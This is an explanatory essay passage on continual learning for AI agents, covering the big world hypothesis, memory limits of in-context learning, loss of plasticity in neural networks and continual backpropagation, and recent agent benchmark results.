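Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton made the second case in *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that in many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Such an agent can't store the best action for every situation, however long it trains, so it has to rely on approximations. It can do better by continually adjusting its approximation to suit the part of the world it is in.

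This can be true even if the world never changes. Suppose the delivery robot can store only one number for how hard to push a door. Doors in the east wing need a force of 10 and doors in the west wing need 30. The robot alternates between the wings, spending a week in each and opening 100 doors. If it permanently stores 20, it is wrong by 10 at every door, a total error of 1,000 a week. If it keeps learning and halves its error after each door, its errors after a move are 20, 10, 5 and so on, a total of about 40.

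A robot with room for two numbers could store both forces and stop learning. Defenders of broad training can therefore answer that today's models can already store a great deal and will grow. Javed and Sutton reply that the world grows too, because better sensors supply more data and the other agents in it also become more complex. A software agent in 2026 may work in code that other agents rewrite every day, so more computing power enlarges both the agent and what it has to understand.

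In-context learning complicates the argument, because it is also a form of learning after deployment. A robot that writes "push harder in the west wing" in a file has adapted without changing any weights. Such notes fit Langley's idea of piecemeal repair well, because the agent can write one after a single failure, a person can read it, and deleting it leaves everything else intact.

But a context has limited room. If it holds a million tokens and each action and its result take up 2,000, it is full after 500 actions. The agent must then summarize or discard something, and it can't know which details a later change will make important. Files extend this memory, and Faisal reports that the first-place paper in the ARC Prize paper competition lets a model search its complete history with code. Some knowledge is hard to put into words, such as how a slightly damaged leg feels when a robot walks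 on it.

Changing the weights avoids these limits, but *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), by Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, showed that ordinary neural networks can gradually lose the ability to learn. This differs from forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it acquires new ones, because a network that has lost plasticity also does badly on the new task.

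In one experiment, they gave a network a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. The tasks were about equally hard, so a network that kept its ability to learn should have done as well on the last as on the first. Instead, its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a much simpler linear model achieves. They found a similar decline in reinforcement learning, when a simulated four-legged robot had to keep adapting to changes in friction.

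Part of the explanation is that some units in the network stop responding. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its input becomes negative for every example, it always outputs zero and the usual training method no longer changes its weights. As more units reach this state, the network has fewer left to learn with.

Dohare and colleagues' method, continual backpropagation, repeatedly resets a small fraction of the least useful units to random values. The reset units start with no influence on the output, so they don't disturb what the network already does, and they get some time to become useful before they can be reset again. This kept the networks learning throughout the experiments. Some simpler methods, such as penalizing large weights, also reduced the loss of learning ability.

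This evidence is a serious problem for plans to let agents train themselves indefinitely with standard methods. It doesn't apply to in-context learning, which doesn't change the weights, or to retraining a model from an earlier copy. The networks tested were also far smaller than today's language models, few of which are trained on thousands of separate tasks in a row, so the experiments don't show how quickly a large model would lose plasticity.

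In late 2026, the most successful agents on unfamiliar tasks rely on fixed weights and external memory. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to get a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. That score depended on the model keeping its reasoning from one move to the next. In one competition entry, Frieder's agent used weights from reinforcement learning, but that training came before the test games. These results favour varied training and in-context learning for tasks that last hours.

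These results leave the dispute open for agents that work for months. Each AGNI task contains one alteration before it ends, and each AdaExploreBench episode contains one rule change. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish reliable adaptation to several changes, in very long tasks, or in open-ended use. A fair test of Javed and Sutton's argument would compare an agent that keeps notes with one that also updates its weights, and let changes accumulate until the agents' memory could no longer hold everything they had learned.
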